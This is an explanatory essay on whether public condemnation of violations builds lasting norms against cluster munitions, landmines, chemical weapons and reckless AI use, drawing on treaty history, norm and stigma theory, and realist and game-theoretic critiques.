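# Whether public condemnation of violations can build lasting norms against dangerous weapons and reckless uses of AI

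## Norms, stigma and the weapons treaties

When a government uses a weapon that much of the world rejects, other governments, international bodies and campaign groups often condemn it publicly. Scholars and campaigners disagree about what this achieves. Some hold that condemnation stigmatizes the weapon, which restrains later use and makes later bans easier to achieve. Others think it changes little, or that it mainly draws attention to how often states break the rule. The dispute developed over landmines, poison gas and cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small explosives over a wide area). It is now also relevant to the misuse of artificial intelligence in war and its reckless release by companies.

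The Syrian civil war illustrates the dispute over whether condemnation works. In July 2012 Syrian activists posted videos of cluster munition remnants near Hama, and on 14 October the campaign group Human Rights Watch published evidence of many more strikes. The Syrian army said the next day that the reports were untrue and that it "does not possess such bombs". The strikes continued. Within days Human Rights Watch (2012) had evidence of ten new ones, and villagers in Eastern al-Buwayda described a bomb that wounded three young men on 17 October. Foreign ministers from Belgium to Mexico condemned the attacks that same week. In May 2013, 107 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution condemning them. By July, 113 states had condemned the attacks, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2013), part of a survey run by campaign groups. Over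 the year to June 2013, researchers identified at least 204 cluster munitions at 152 places in Syria.

Syria had never joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, so using them did not breach any obligation under it. Syria still denied using them, even as it continued to do so. The denial can be cited as evidence that condemnation matters, and the continued use as evidence that it doesn't. It remains unclear whether the 113 condemnations affected Syria's behaviour or that of other governments considering the weapon. It is also unclear whether the same process could work for AI, where investigators seldom find physical evidence comparable to a bomb fragment with a factory stamp.

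### Terms

In this debate, a norm is a shared standard of what a given kind of actor, such as a state or a company, ought not to do. Stigma is disgrace attached to a weapon or practice, so that whoever uses it loses standing. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden act an option. A commander who wants to fire cluster rockets but holds back for fear of the outcry is responding to stigma. If nobody planning the attack even suggests using them, the reason is probably a taboo.

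A violation is an act that breaks a norm, whether or not a treaty binds the actor to that norm. An accusation is a public claim that a named actor did a particular thing. Condemnation is a public statement that a particular act was wrong. Attribution means establishing who or what caused a harm and who is accountable for it.

A violation can be condemned even when nobody can establish who committed it. Austria's foreign minister, the first to speak up about Syria, asked only for urgent clarification, which is well short of condemnation. Human Rights Watch based its attribution largely on physical traces, including worn paint on the lugs that had held the bombs to an aircraft and markings from Soviet state factories of the 1970s and early 1980s. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, replied that it was "difficult" to establish where the munitions came from. In northern Mali in May 2026,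 somebody used cluster munitions, but Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that nobody could confirm who, so there was no one to accuse.

Breaking a treaty is also a different thing from breaking a norm. A treaty binds those who have consented to it. In *Lebanon/Israel* (2026), Human Rights Watch concluded that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, fired cluster munitions into the Israeli town of Metula twice in March 2026. Lebanon has joined the ban, but the ban does not formally bind a non-state group. Hezbollah claimed the rocket attacks and denied using, or even possessing, cluster munitions. (The general laws of war do bind it, and Human Rights Watch called the attacks unlawful on that ground.)

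States outside the ban on cluster munitions also hold one another to its standard. When Cambodia's mine authority condemned Thailand's use of the weapons in their 2025 border conflict, it conceded that Cambodia had not joined the ban either, according to AKP's *CMAA Condemns Use of Cluster Munitions by Thai Forces*. Of the governments that first condemned Syria through the 2013 vote, 37 had not signed the ban, including Israel and Thailand. A sceptic can fairly reply that a standard a state never accepted is only other states' preference. Answering that objection requires looking at how accused outsiders behave, particularly whether they act as though they owe anyone an explanation.

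### How a cluster munition works

A cluster munition is a rocket, missile, artillery shell, mortar round or aircraft bomb that carries submunitions, also called bomblets, and typically opens in the air to scatter them. A 122mm rocket of the kind apparently fired at Metula reportedly holds 45 to 56 submunitions, while the Soviet RBK-500 bomb, found in Syria, holds 565. After one strike on Eastern al-Buwayda, a local activist saw small holes in walls and streets across perhaps 200 metres. An attacker who fires a cluster munition at a military target in a town will therefore very likely hit the people who live around it.

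Many submunitions do not explode when they land. These duds can lie in fields, on roofs and in bushes for decades, until somebody clears them or sets them off. The failure rate has long been disputed. A relatively modern submunition that Israel used in Lebanon had a claimed failure rate of 1 to 2 percent, but a 2007 study found it was close to 10 percent, according to *Cluster Munitions*, a teaching unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimates that 10 to 40 percent fail in practice. Even at 10 percent, a single RBK-500 cluster bomb leaves about 56 live bomblets behind.

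In Laos, submunitions left from the Vietnam War killed or injured 47 people between 2021 and 2023. In October 2025, a ten-year-old Cambodian, Sern Sovann, died after reportedly bringing home an object from a field. Cambodia's mine action centre blamed a submunition that Thai artillery had fired that July, but the Thai military denied this (Human Rights Watch, *Alleged Cluster Munition Remnant Kills Cambodian Boy*, 2025). Three months before his death, the Royal Thai Army (2025) had stated that its munitions have no long-term residual effects on civilians.

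Direct attacks and duds killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025. Of the victims whose status was recorded, 87 percent were civilians.

### Four treaties

Campaigners sometimes count both states parties and signatories that have not ratified as members of a treaty. A state party has accepted the treaty as binding law by ratifying or acceding to it. A signatory that has not ratified has declared an intention to join, and in the meantime has little obligation beyond not defeating the treaty's purpose. Human Rights Watch, for example, appealed to the "124 countries that are members" of the cluster munition ban, a figure that adds 12 signatories to 112 states parties.

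The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty with separate protocols on classes of weapon such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has more than 120 states parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It works by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others want. This rule helps explain the broad membership, since the major military powers have less to fear from a forum in which they can block decisions. In November 2006, months after heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon, the members failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate about them. Norway then took the issue out of the CCW and invited willing states to Oslo.

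The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and it obliges states to destroy what they hold. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in amounts consistent with that purpose. It also has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Membership is close to universal, with 193 states parties. Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

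A coalition of smaller and middle-sized states and campaign groups brought about the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outside the CCW. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which are set off by a person's presence or touch, but does not cover anti-vehicle mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the treaty bound 162 countries by late 2026, after three had joined and five had withdrawn, and Ukraine claimed to have suspended its obligations. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020.

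The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed that model. Negotiators adopted it in Dublin in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. States parties may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or help anyone else to do so, and under Article 21 they must discourage other states from using them. They have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, with extensions on request, and they must assist victims. The treaty has no inspectorate. States report on their own compliance, and campaigners do most of the monitoring through their annual *Cluster Munition Monitor*.

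The drafters had to decide whether to ban all cluster munitions or only the unreliable models. Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued almost to the end for banning only old types with high dud rates. The 2007 findings from Lebanon weakened their case, and campaigners added that even submunitions that work perfectly land across a wide area. The resulting ban covers any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, unless it meets all five conditions for an exemption: it must carry fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, destroy itself electronically if it fails, and be able to deactivate itself. The ban binds only states that have joined the treaty, which China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have not.

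### Three tests of durability

A durable norm still shapes conduct, speech and institutions after serious violations and under security pressure. A rule's durability is unknown until someone has had reason to break it. Conduct, speech and institutions can each serve as a test of durability, but each misleads when taken alone.

The first test of a norm against a weapon is whether states still use, make or transfer it. Since 2008 there has been no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any state party to the treaty banning them. But between mid-2025 and mid-2026, five states outside the treaty used them (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine), and researchers found evidence of production in nine countries.

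The treaty does not account for all of that difference, because governments that never expected to need cluster munitions found it easiest to join, and a state at peace can easily abstain from using them. Selection does not explain everything either, since France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had all used the weapon and still ratified a ban that covered every type they owned. The data on use are also incomplete. Allegations against Israel, Pakistan and possibly the United States remained unconfirmed in the 2026 monitoring report, as The National noted in *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). A count of use alone would also miss transfers. The United States had hardly used the weapon since 2003, but it announced at least seven shipments to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024.

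What an accused government says is a second kind of evidence. A denial suggests that it thinks an admission would do it some harm, and an excuse suggests that it feels a need to justify itself. Boasting would be the worst sign for a norm. Russia has denied using cluster munitions in Ukraine, although Human Rights Watch documented many such attacks in *Ukraine* (2023). The Thai army instead made excuses in July 2025. It said that it would use such munitions as necessary against military targets, that they were not antipersonnel landmines, and that the convention bound Thailand no more than it bound the United States or Russia. The army was refusing the norm, but rather defensively, and it relied on the better-established rule against landmines.

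Statements are easy to make, however, and a denial may have little to do with the weapon. When a missile with a cluster warhead killed at least 58 people at Kramatorsk railway station in April 2022, Russia denied responsibility the same day, as Human Rights Watch's *Death at the Station* (2023) recounts. Any government would want to disown that attack, whatever had caused the deaths. Russia has also long argued that cluster munitions are lawful and that the harm comes from using them improperly, according to Reuters in *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Condemnation can be just as easy. Thailand voted to condemn Syria in 2013, two years after a border conflict in which, Cambodia says, Thai forces used cluster munitions themselves.

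Institutions change more slowly. They include national laws, treaty membership, budgets for clearance and victim assistance, and bank and pension fund rules against investing in manufacturers. By 2018, 48 financial institutions had comprehensive policies against financing cluster munition producers. Because such commitments take effort to undo, a reversal is informative. Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025), at least 47 countries condemned the move.

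Membership totals are a poor guide to such changes. The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 states parties in September 2024 and 112 again in 2026, but in between it lost Lithuania, which borders Belarus and Russian territory, and gained Vanuatu, a Pacific island state (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM*). That exchange is bad for the norm's chances of holding when states feel threatened, but the total does not show it. Laws and memberships can also outlast the convictions that produced them.

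Syria shows why the tests should be applied together. In September 2011 its delegate told the states parties that Syria appreciated the efforts to ban cluster munitions but could not sign because of Israel's occupation of the Golan Heights. Thirteen months later its army denied having any cluster munitions. Judged only by these statements, Syria would seem to have half accepted the norm.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and reckless deployment

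An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely does not qualify, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, according to an overview by the Turkish news channel Anews. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. In November 2026, the CCW's members agreed only to keep working on the matter for another two years. Outsiders can find the casing a cluster munition leaves behind, but they can rarely observe what happens inside a weapon system at the moment of attack, which determines whether it counts as autonomous.

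An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. Because a person makes the final choice, it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however quickly that person approves. In practice the distinction is slight, because an officer who spends a few seconds on each suggestion adds much less judgement than one who checks the intelligence behind it. The bomb used may be ordinary, and whether software selected the target cannot be determined from the damage. Responsibility may lie with the officer, the commander who set the pace, the developer, or some combination of them.

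Reckless deployment means testing or releasing an AI system despite a known or knowable serious risk and without adequate safeguards. The definition includes knowable risks so that a company cannot excuse itself by declining to look. It includes testing because a system can do harm before any customer has it. A failure that no reasonable check would have caught is an accident under this definition, and a company that finds a serious risk and contains it properly has not been reckless, even if the system is dangerous. "Adequate" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. The Convention on Cluster Munitions lists five conditions that a weapon either meets or does not, but there is no comparable, generally accepted list for AI safeguards. Anyone who condemns a release therefore has to argue both what the standard should be and that the company failed to meet it.

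## The view that condemning violations builds the norm

Supporters of condemnation expect it to affect what other governments conclude from a violation. They generally don't expect it to stop the offending government, at least at first. Their case draws mainly on constructivism, a school of international relations that explains states' behavior partly by their shared ideas and expectations.

### How a norm can survive being broken

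Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986) argued in *International organization* that a norm, unlike a supposed law of nature, can survive events that contradict it. A drunk driver breaks the law against drunk driving without refuting it, and the law might survive even if half the population drove drunk. Whether it does depends largely on how the community judges and responds to the violations.

So to know whether a norm still has force, an observer has to study what violators say and how others answer. Kratochwil and Ruggie give an example from trade. After the unrest of May 1968, France restricted imports in a way that the GATT, then the world trade agreement, did not allow. It asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding", which they gave. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought the episode showed the rules working, since France felt that it owed its partners an explanation and they were willing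 to consider one. Other scholars had taken it as a sign that respect for the rules was eroding.

Kratochwil and Ruggie limited this reasoning by accepting that conduct alone is enough to judge a norm where violations are "widespread, persistent, and unexcused". The view could therefore be shown to be wrong, but this condition is rarely met because governments nearly always offer some excuse. A norm could lose most of its practical force well before then. Kratochwil and Ruggie also conceded that governments can manipulate what they say, and that power may influence whose excuses others accept. They thought such statements should therefore be handled carefully, like any other evidence.

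### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how a norm spreads. Committed individuals and groups, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, did this for the protection of the war wounded after what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and then "cascades", as other states adopt it more quickly and with less pressure from their own citizens. In the last stage, states internalize the norm and stop debating it.

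Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of the world's states have accepted it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty countries, but after 1930, when it did, some 48 more adopted it within twenty years. The campaign against landmines had the support of 60 states, about a third of the total, in May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the Mine Ban Treaty by December. They acknowledged that nobody had explained why tipping happens or could predict when it would.

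Condemnation matters most during the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink describe that stage as socialization, in which states and campaigners praise those who follow the norm and censure those who don't, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. They suggest three reasons a government might care. It may want legitimacy, partly because its own citizens judge it by what other countries say about it. It may also want to belong, and its leaders may want to be well regarded and to think well of themselves.

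Whether a norm has tipped depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose would be compromised without it, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. The norm against cluster munitions is hard to classify by this standard, because well over half the world's states have joined the ban but the largest military powers have not. The landmine norm cascaded without the United States, so a norm doesn't need every critical state, but it is unclear how many can be missing.

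Finnemore and Sikkink also warned that many new norms never reach a tipping point. Many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, and that campaign failed. Drawing on work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, they proposed that norms do best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the causal chain to the injury is short. A norm against cluster munitions fits both conditions well.

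They treat the existence of a norm as separate from its effect on behaviour. The United States explained at length why it still needed mines in South Korea, and they reasoned that it would not have had to explain itself if there were no norm against mines. Excuses of this kind are evidence that a norm exists, but the United States still kept the mines. Showing that a norm restrains anyone requires evidence about behaviour.

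### The taboo against poison gas

The fullest historical case concerns chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, found that the usual explanations for the rarity of gas warfare, fear of retaliation and the weapon's limited usefulness, are not sufficient. In the Second World War the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, although it faced no threat of retaliation and gas would have been very effective. Military establishments had also judged gas useful on many occasions.

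Fear of retaliation did matter in that war, but Price and Tannenwald ask why gas inspired a special dread when firebombing and submarine attacks on civilian shipping did not. They also point out that armed forces were poorly prepared to use gas, because legal and moral opposition had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. If they are right, a norm can have much of its effect years before any battle, through what armies buy and train for, and a study of commanders' decisions in the field alone would miss that effect.

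Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, regards the taboo against gas as a product of history, in which chance played a large part. He does not think dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons. People already associated gas with poison, which earlier rules had forbidden, and this helped the taboo take hold. In an interview for *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, Price said that users who would not acknowledge using gas had also reinforced the idea that it was aberrant. The programme's host compared the norm to a dotted line that had become a solid red one by the end of the twentieth century.

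When Iraq used gas in the 1980s, governments reacted weakly, which Price says fit a longer habit of tolerating its use outside the industrialized world. The reaction to the 2013 chemical attack in Syria was much stronger, and Price argued at the time that it was reinforcing the taboo on chemical weapons. He noted that no other governments were eager to follow Syria's example. He thought the Bush administration might have done more damage to the norm against torture than Syria did to the chemical weapons taboo, because many governments could be willing to copy the administration.

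The weak reaction to Iraq's attacks came shortly before the strongest rule of all, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Price describes as a response to those attacks. Perhaps a shocking violation can lead to a stricter rule without much condemnation at the time. Or the treaty may owe more to other causes, such as the end of the Cold War in the same years. Either way, the case is better evidence that violations can strengthen norms than that condemning them does.

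### What stigma adds

The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the concept of stigma in the 1960s to describe an attribute that deeply discredits the person who has it. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applied it to states. Her definition has four components: others label somebody as different, attach a stereotype to the label, separate "them" from "us", and treat the labelled party as lower in status and discriminate against it. She mentions the Corruption Perceptions Index as labelling that can fall short of this. The index ranks countries and affects the aid they get, but full stigma also involves loss of status.

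This is a demanding standard for condemnation to meet. A UN resolution labels a government, but the government is hardly stigmatized unless it then loses something, such as a contract, an invitation or the trust of its partners.

Adler-Nissen also explains why condemnation might be worthwhile even if the accused ignores it. States often disagree about which norms hold their society together, and treating one of them as a violator shows the others where the limits are. She compares this to the public scaffold, where the crowd learned what the law was. On this account, the effect on the audience matters more than the effect on the offender, so the 113 states that condemned Syria's cluster bombs could have influenced one another, or governments considering the weapon, without influencing Syria.

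Accused states have some choice in how they respond, though. Adler-Nissen distinguishes states that accept a stigma (her example is Germany), reject it (Austria), or turn it back on their accusers and take pride in it (Cuba).

Goffman wrote about the stigma attached to persons, and Adler-Nissen about the stigma attached to states, but campaigners want to stigmatize a weapon. If they succeed, using the weapon should disgrace anyone, including friends. If critics condemn only governments that were already unpopular, the condemnation probably reflects that unpopularity rather than a stigma on the weapon.

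### One violation, step by step

Suppose a government that has not joined the ban on cluster munitions fires cluster rockets into a town across its border.

First, investigators document the attack. They photograph casings and bomblets, identify the model and publish what they find. An attacker that believes using the weapon is disgraceful should try to prevent this, for example by keeping investigators out. There should also be little argument about whether the weapon counts as a cluster munition. Finnemore and Sikkink expect such agreement to be easier once states have written a norm into law, because the text clarifies what a violation is.

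Once somebody accuses the government by name, the theory predicts that it will respond and discuss the weapon. Governments seldom explain why they fired ordinary shells, so silence would suggest that the accused government sees cluster rockets much as it sees ordinary shells.

When many states condemn an attack, the informative condemnations come from the attacker's allies, its arms suppliers and states that own the weapon themselves, because the attacker's enemies would condemn it anyway. If the norm is growing, the group should also be wider than it was after the last comparable attack. For example, a wider group of states condemned Syria's gas attacks than had condemned Iraq's.

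The accused government responds with a denial or an excuse, perhaps that the rockets belonged to someone else or that it faced an emergency. If the theory is right, it will not claim that it may use the weapon whenever it likes, and over several episodes the excuses will get narrower as governments drop the ones that nobody accepted.

After that, condemnation should begin to put pressure on the attacker's partners. Allies face awkward questions in parliament, and banks reconsider their loans to the manufacturer. In *Stigmatizing Cluster Munitions*, Hunt (2020), who works for the campaign group Mines Action Canada, writes that at least two producers in countries outside the treaty stopped making cluster munitions and cited the investment climate. Campaigners counted 166 institutions with $31 billion invested in producers in 2017, and 88 with $9 billion a year later. The fall is partly an effect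 of how they counted, because when a company stops making the weapon, its investors drop off the list whether or not they have changed their minds.

On this view, diplomats will later cite the attack as something that must not happen again. If the next government accused instead cites it as proof that everybody does this, the episode has weakened the norm. The Thai army came close to making that argument in 2025, when it pointed to the United States and Russia.

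Finally, the episode contributes to a new rule, such as a treaty, a national law or stricter wording in a joint declaration. This may take years, and other events in that time may also influence the rule. Evidence that the condemnation contributed would include negotiators citing the episode in their arguments, or governments changing position soon after it and giving it as their reason.

The early steps require little of anyone involved, so lost contracts and new laws are better evidence that a norm has force. Campaigners naturally have far more evidence of the early steps.

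The theory also risks being impossible to disprove, because its supporters can count a denial, an excuse or an outcry as a sign of the norm's strength, and a weak outcry as a stage before a stronger one. It is testable only if they say beforehand what evidence would count against it. Such evidence would include states openly claiming a right to use the weapon, allies repeatedly staying silent, or a growing number of states citing past violations as permission.

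### The duty to condemn

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have argued for years over whether to condemn all use of the weapon, no matter who uses it. Article 21(2) requires them to promote the treaty's norms and make their "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. *The Case for Condemnation* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues from this legal duty that members should condemn use by anyone in any circumstances. It argues that doing so promotes the norm and puts pressure even on governments and armed groups outside the treaty, particularly those that want a reputation as responsible actors.

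The members' joint statements became stricter at first. In Vientiane in 2010 they condemned use "that causes unacceptable harm to civilian populations and objects, by any actor". Human Rights Watch and IHRC read this as condemning all use, but a government could have read it as condemning only harmful use. The Beirut declaration of 2011 replaced "that" with a comma and "which", so the sentence described all use as harmful. In Dubrovnik in 2015 the members dropped the clause about harm and condemned "any use of cluster munitions by any actor".

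Australia, Canada, Lithuania and the United Kingdom entered formal reservations to that sentence. All four are military allies of the United States, which has not joined the ban. They relied on Article 21(3), which lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Australia said the new wording left no room for cooperation that the treaty expressly permits. Canada called the wording inconsistent with Article 21 and said such cooperation met "legitimate security requirements". Lithuania, which would leave the treaty in 2025, had the same concern about joint operations. The United Kingdom added that the declaration might discourage other states from joining.

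As a concession to the four objectors, the members' annual reports from 2016 to 2019 condemned any use by any actor "in conformity with Article 21". Cuba and Nicaragua insisted on a footnote that called the phrase ambiguous, with some justification. The objectors wanted it to limit condemnation, but the Dubrovnik Action Plan had already used it in asking members to raise concern about alleged use and condemn documented use. The campaign group Article 36 took it to mean that states conform with Article 21 by condemning use.

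In October 2020 a draft declaration for the treaty's next review conference dropped the phrase and condemned use "by any actor under any circumstances". Human Rights Watch and IHRC published their paper the following April to persuade members to adopt the draft.

They reply to the joint-operations argument by saying that a condemnation is a political statement and prevents nobody from operating alongside an ally. Allies often work together despite having different policies. They add that Article 21(3) permits joint operations but does not permit members to help with prohibited acts during them. Otherwise the article would both require states to discourage the use of cluster munitions and allow them to encourage it. They argue that refusing to condemn is the real breach, because it suggests that a member will tolerate the weapon in an ally's hands.

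They also point to the Mine Ban Treaty, whose members condemned the use of antipersonnel mines "by any actor" in 2019. All but three of the cluster munition treaty's members at the time, including all four objectors, also belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty. The objectors could fairly answer that the Mine Ban Treaty has no legal equivalent of Article 21(3). In practice, though, the United States is outside that treaty too, and the condemnation has not stopped its allies from fighting beside it.

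The reply makes a convincing case that members may condemn all use, but a weaker one that they must. "Best efforts" leaves a government some choice of means, so one that preferred to press an ally in private could claim that this counts as discouraging use. Human Rights Watch and IHRC themselves describe public denunciation as "one way" to promote the norm. A government that made this claim would still need to show that it was pressing its ally, which is hard to do when the pressure is secret.

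For the wider dispute, the most interesting fact may be that four governments entered formal reservations to a sentence in a declaration. If condemnation had no effect, they could simply have agreed to it. They evidently expected the sentence to cause them some trouble with an ally or with their own lawyers. That is modest evidence that condemnation can have consequences. It is also evidence that governments are reluctant to let their friends face those consequences.

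### Whether denial proves stigma

Supporters of condemnation rely heavily on governments' denials as evidence. Hunt writes that states outside the treaty respond to allegations with "passionate denial", and she takes this as a sign that the stigma is strong and growing. The inference is plausible, but a government can have other reasons to deny an attack.

Governments may deny using cluster munitions out of legal caution. Indiscriminate attacks are unlawful whether or not a state has joined the ban, so an official who admits firing cluster rockets into a town may be helping a future prosecutor. Denial may also be a habit. Some governments at war deny almost everything, including strikes on hospitals and their own losses, so their denials are weak evidence about any particular weapon.

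How much a denial proves depends on how likely it would have been without any stigma. Suppose that a government would deny using a stigmatized weapon 95 percent of the time, and would deny using an ordinary one in the same circumstances 90 percent of the time. Its denial then raises the odds that the weapon is stigmatized by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If it would deny an ordinary weapon only 20 percent of the time, the factor is 4.75. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any government whose record is known.)

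It is therefore useful to compare what a government says about cluster munitions with what it says about other weapons in the same war. After the attacks on Metula in March 2026, Hezbollah claimed responsibility for the rocket attacks and denied only the use of cluster munitions. A habit of denial doesn't explain that difference, although legal caution still might.

Denial also fits poorly into Adler-Nissen's three responses, since a government that denies using a weapon neither accepts the stigma nor disputes that the weapon deserves it. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West from the Cold War to Crimea, adds a fourth response, stigma evasion, which seems closer to denial. A state that evades stigma tries to avoid the label without challenging the standard.

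Price's remark about gas suggests a stronger argument that doesn't depend on motives. A government that denies using a weapon, whether from shame, fear of a court or a habit of lying, gives up the chance to defend its use. The next government that wants to use the weapon then has no open precedent to cite, so even an insincere denial helps the norm. But denial doesn't help the people under attack, and a government that finds it easy can go on using the weapon for years.

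Private behaviour would be better evidence of shame, since governments have less reason to put on a show in private. Hunt mentions stories of officials from countries outside the treaty who asked campaigners to stop drawing attention to their governments' use of cluster munitions, reportedly without disputing the allegations. If the stories are accurate, neither habit nor legal caution explains them very well, because the officials were in effect admitting the attacks to the people most likely to publicize them. But Hunt names no country or official, and the stories come from campaigners with an interest in believing that the stigma works.

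## The views that condemnation changes little, backfires, or depends on who speaks

Critics of condemnation disagree about what is wrong with it. Realists think it changes little, for better or worse. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing violations can lead other states to commit their own. Terman (2023), in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, argues that the effect depends mostly on who condemns whom. Evidence for one of these views can count against another. For example, if condemnation by a rival makes a government more defiant, the realists are wrong, because the condemnation had an effect.

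### The realist objection

Realists in international relations explain what states do mainly by their power and their need for security. They argue that governments give up weapons they do not need. A government whose air force has precise missiles can manage without cluster bombs, so it signs the ban and presents a military judgement as a moral one. States that still want the weapon do not join the treaty.

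Treaty membership would be much the same whether the realists were right or wrong. Better evidence would be a case in which a government held back from a weapon it had good military reasons to use. The American decision not to use gas against dug-in Japanese troops, which Price and Tannenwald describe, seems to be such a case. A realist can always reply that the weapon must have been less useful than it looked, but that reply makes realism as hard to disprove as the theory it criticizes. A fair test would have to establish the military need beforehand, for instance from an army's own planning papers.

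Realists also hold that states' own interests guide whom they condemn, and the evidence mostly supports this claim. Terman told UChicago News that China's allies, including many Muslim nations, have refused to condemn its alleged abuse of the Uyghurs because they fear harming a profitable partnership. The United States was similarly reluctant to criticize Saudi Arabia over the death of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018.

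Governments may also condemn others to please their own voters. In *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (2025), Bassan-Nygate reports two survey experiments in the United States. In the first, respondents read about an imaginary country that violated human rights. Those who also read that the American government had criticized it approved of their government more, and thought it more committed to human rights, than the others did. A government can benefit at home from a condemnation that achieves nothing abroad, which may help explain why condemnation is so common. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, where any government may criticize any other's human rights record, France did so about 190 times a year between 2008 and 2020, Spain 173 times and Canada 158.

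The second experiment fits the realist account less well, because respondents rewarded their government for criticizing a foreign country, even an American ally. Domestic politics can thus push a government to condemn its allies, although survey respondents do not have to deal with the dispute that follows.

A self-interested condemnation may still enforce a norm. A shopkeeper who reports a competitor for cheating on weight may only want the competitor's customers, but the competitor still has to fix the scales. The report is ineffective only if everybody discounts what the shopkeeper says.

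Great powers are the hardest cases for supporters of condemnation. The political scientist Graham Allison has argued that no permanent member of the UN Security Council ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. He was writing about China, which in July 2016 lost a case against the Philippines over the South China Sea. *10 Years After the Permanent Court of Arbitration Ruling* (Owen and Guajardo, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concludes that China has shown very little regard for the ruling in the decade since.

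A critic of Allison's essay objected in Rappler, a Philippine news outlet, that listing the great powers' unlawful behaviour made China's behaviour look normal. Even if Allison is right about the record, repeating it could weaken the rule. Carnegie and Carson have developed that worry into a theory.

### How publicity can weaken a rule

Unlike the realists, Carnegie and Carson assume that governments care about disgrace. They call their first mechanism pessimism. Governments do not see most violations, so they overestimate how widely others keep a rule and how badly a violator would fare. When they learn that many states break the rule, they conclude that others value it less than they had thought and that breaking it would have milder consequences. Carnegie and Carson take the idea from sociology, quoting Moore and Tumin, who wrote in 1949 that a normative system "may suffer more from knowledge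 of violations than from the violations themselves".

The second mechanism is threat. A government that learns a hostile neighbour has a forbidden weapon may want the same weapon for defence, while still believing that nobody should have it. Only states that the violator could endanger will react this way, whereas pessimism can spread to states on other continents.

Carnegie and Carson expect a norm to be most fragile early on, when few states follow it and governments can learn a lot about its strength from a single violation. If governments already assume that violations are common, one more revelation should make little difference. Publicity should therefore do the most damage when governments think a rule is followed more widely than it is.

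Like most supporters of condemnation, they expect exposure to strengthen the rule if it will make the violator back down. They worry about exposing violators who will carry on regardless.

### The model

Carnegie and Carson's formal model has three states. State A may break the rule in secret. An enforcer, E, can see what A does, but state B cannot. Chance determines how much A wants the weapon and how severely E can punish A. If A breaks the rule, E either publishes its evidence or hides it, and hiding it leaves E slightly worse off because the concealment may be discovered. If E publishes, A can give up its programme and escape punishment, or continue and be punished. B then decides whether to break the rule as well.

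Suppose, with invented figures, that B values each state that keeps the rule at 5, that owning the weapon is worth 3 to B, and that being able to match an armed A is worth another 4. If A keeps the rule, B gets 10 by keeping it too (5 for each state) and 8 by arming (5 for A's restraint and 3 for the weapon). If A is armed, B gets 5 by keeping the rule and 7 by arming. B will therefore arm if it knows that A has. If B is unsure, it will hold back as long as it thinks the chance that A is armed is below one half.

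E should hide a violation only if A would not back down if exposed, and B would arm if it knew the truth but not if it were left in doubt. Otherwise E should publish, because exposure solves the problem if A would back down, and hiding the violation gains nothing if B would make the same choice either way.

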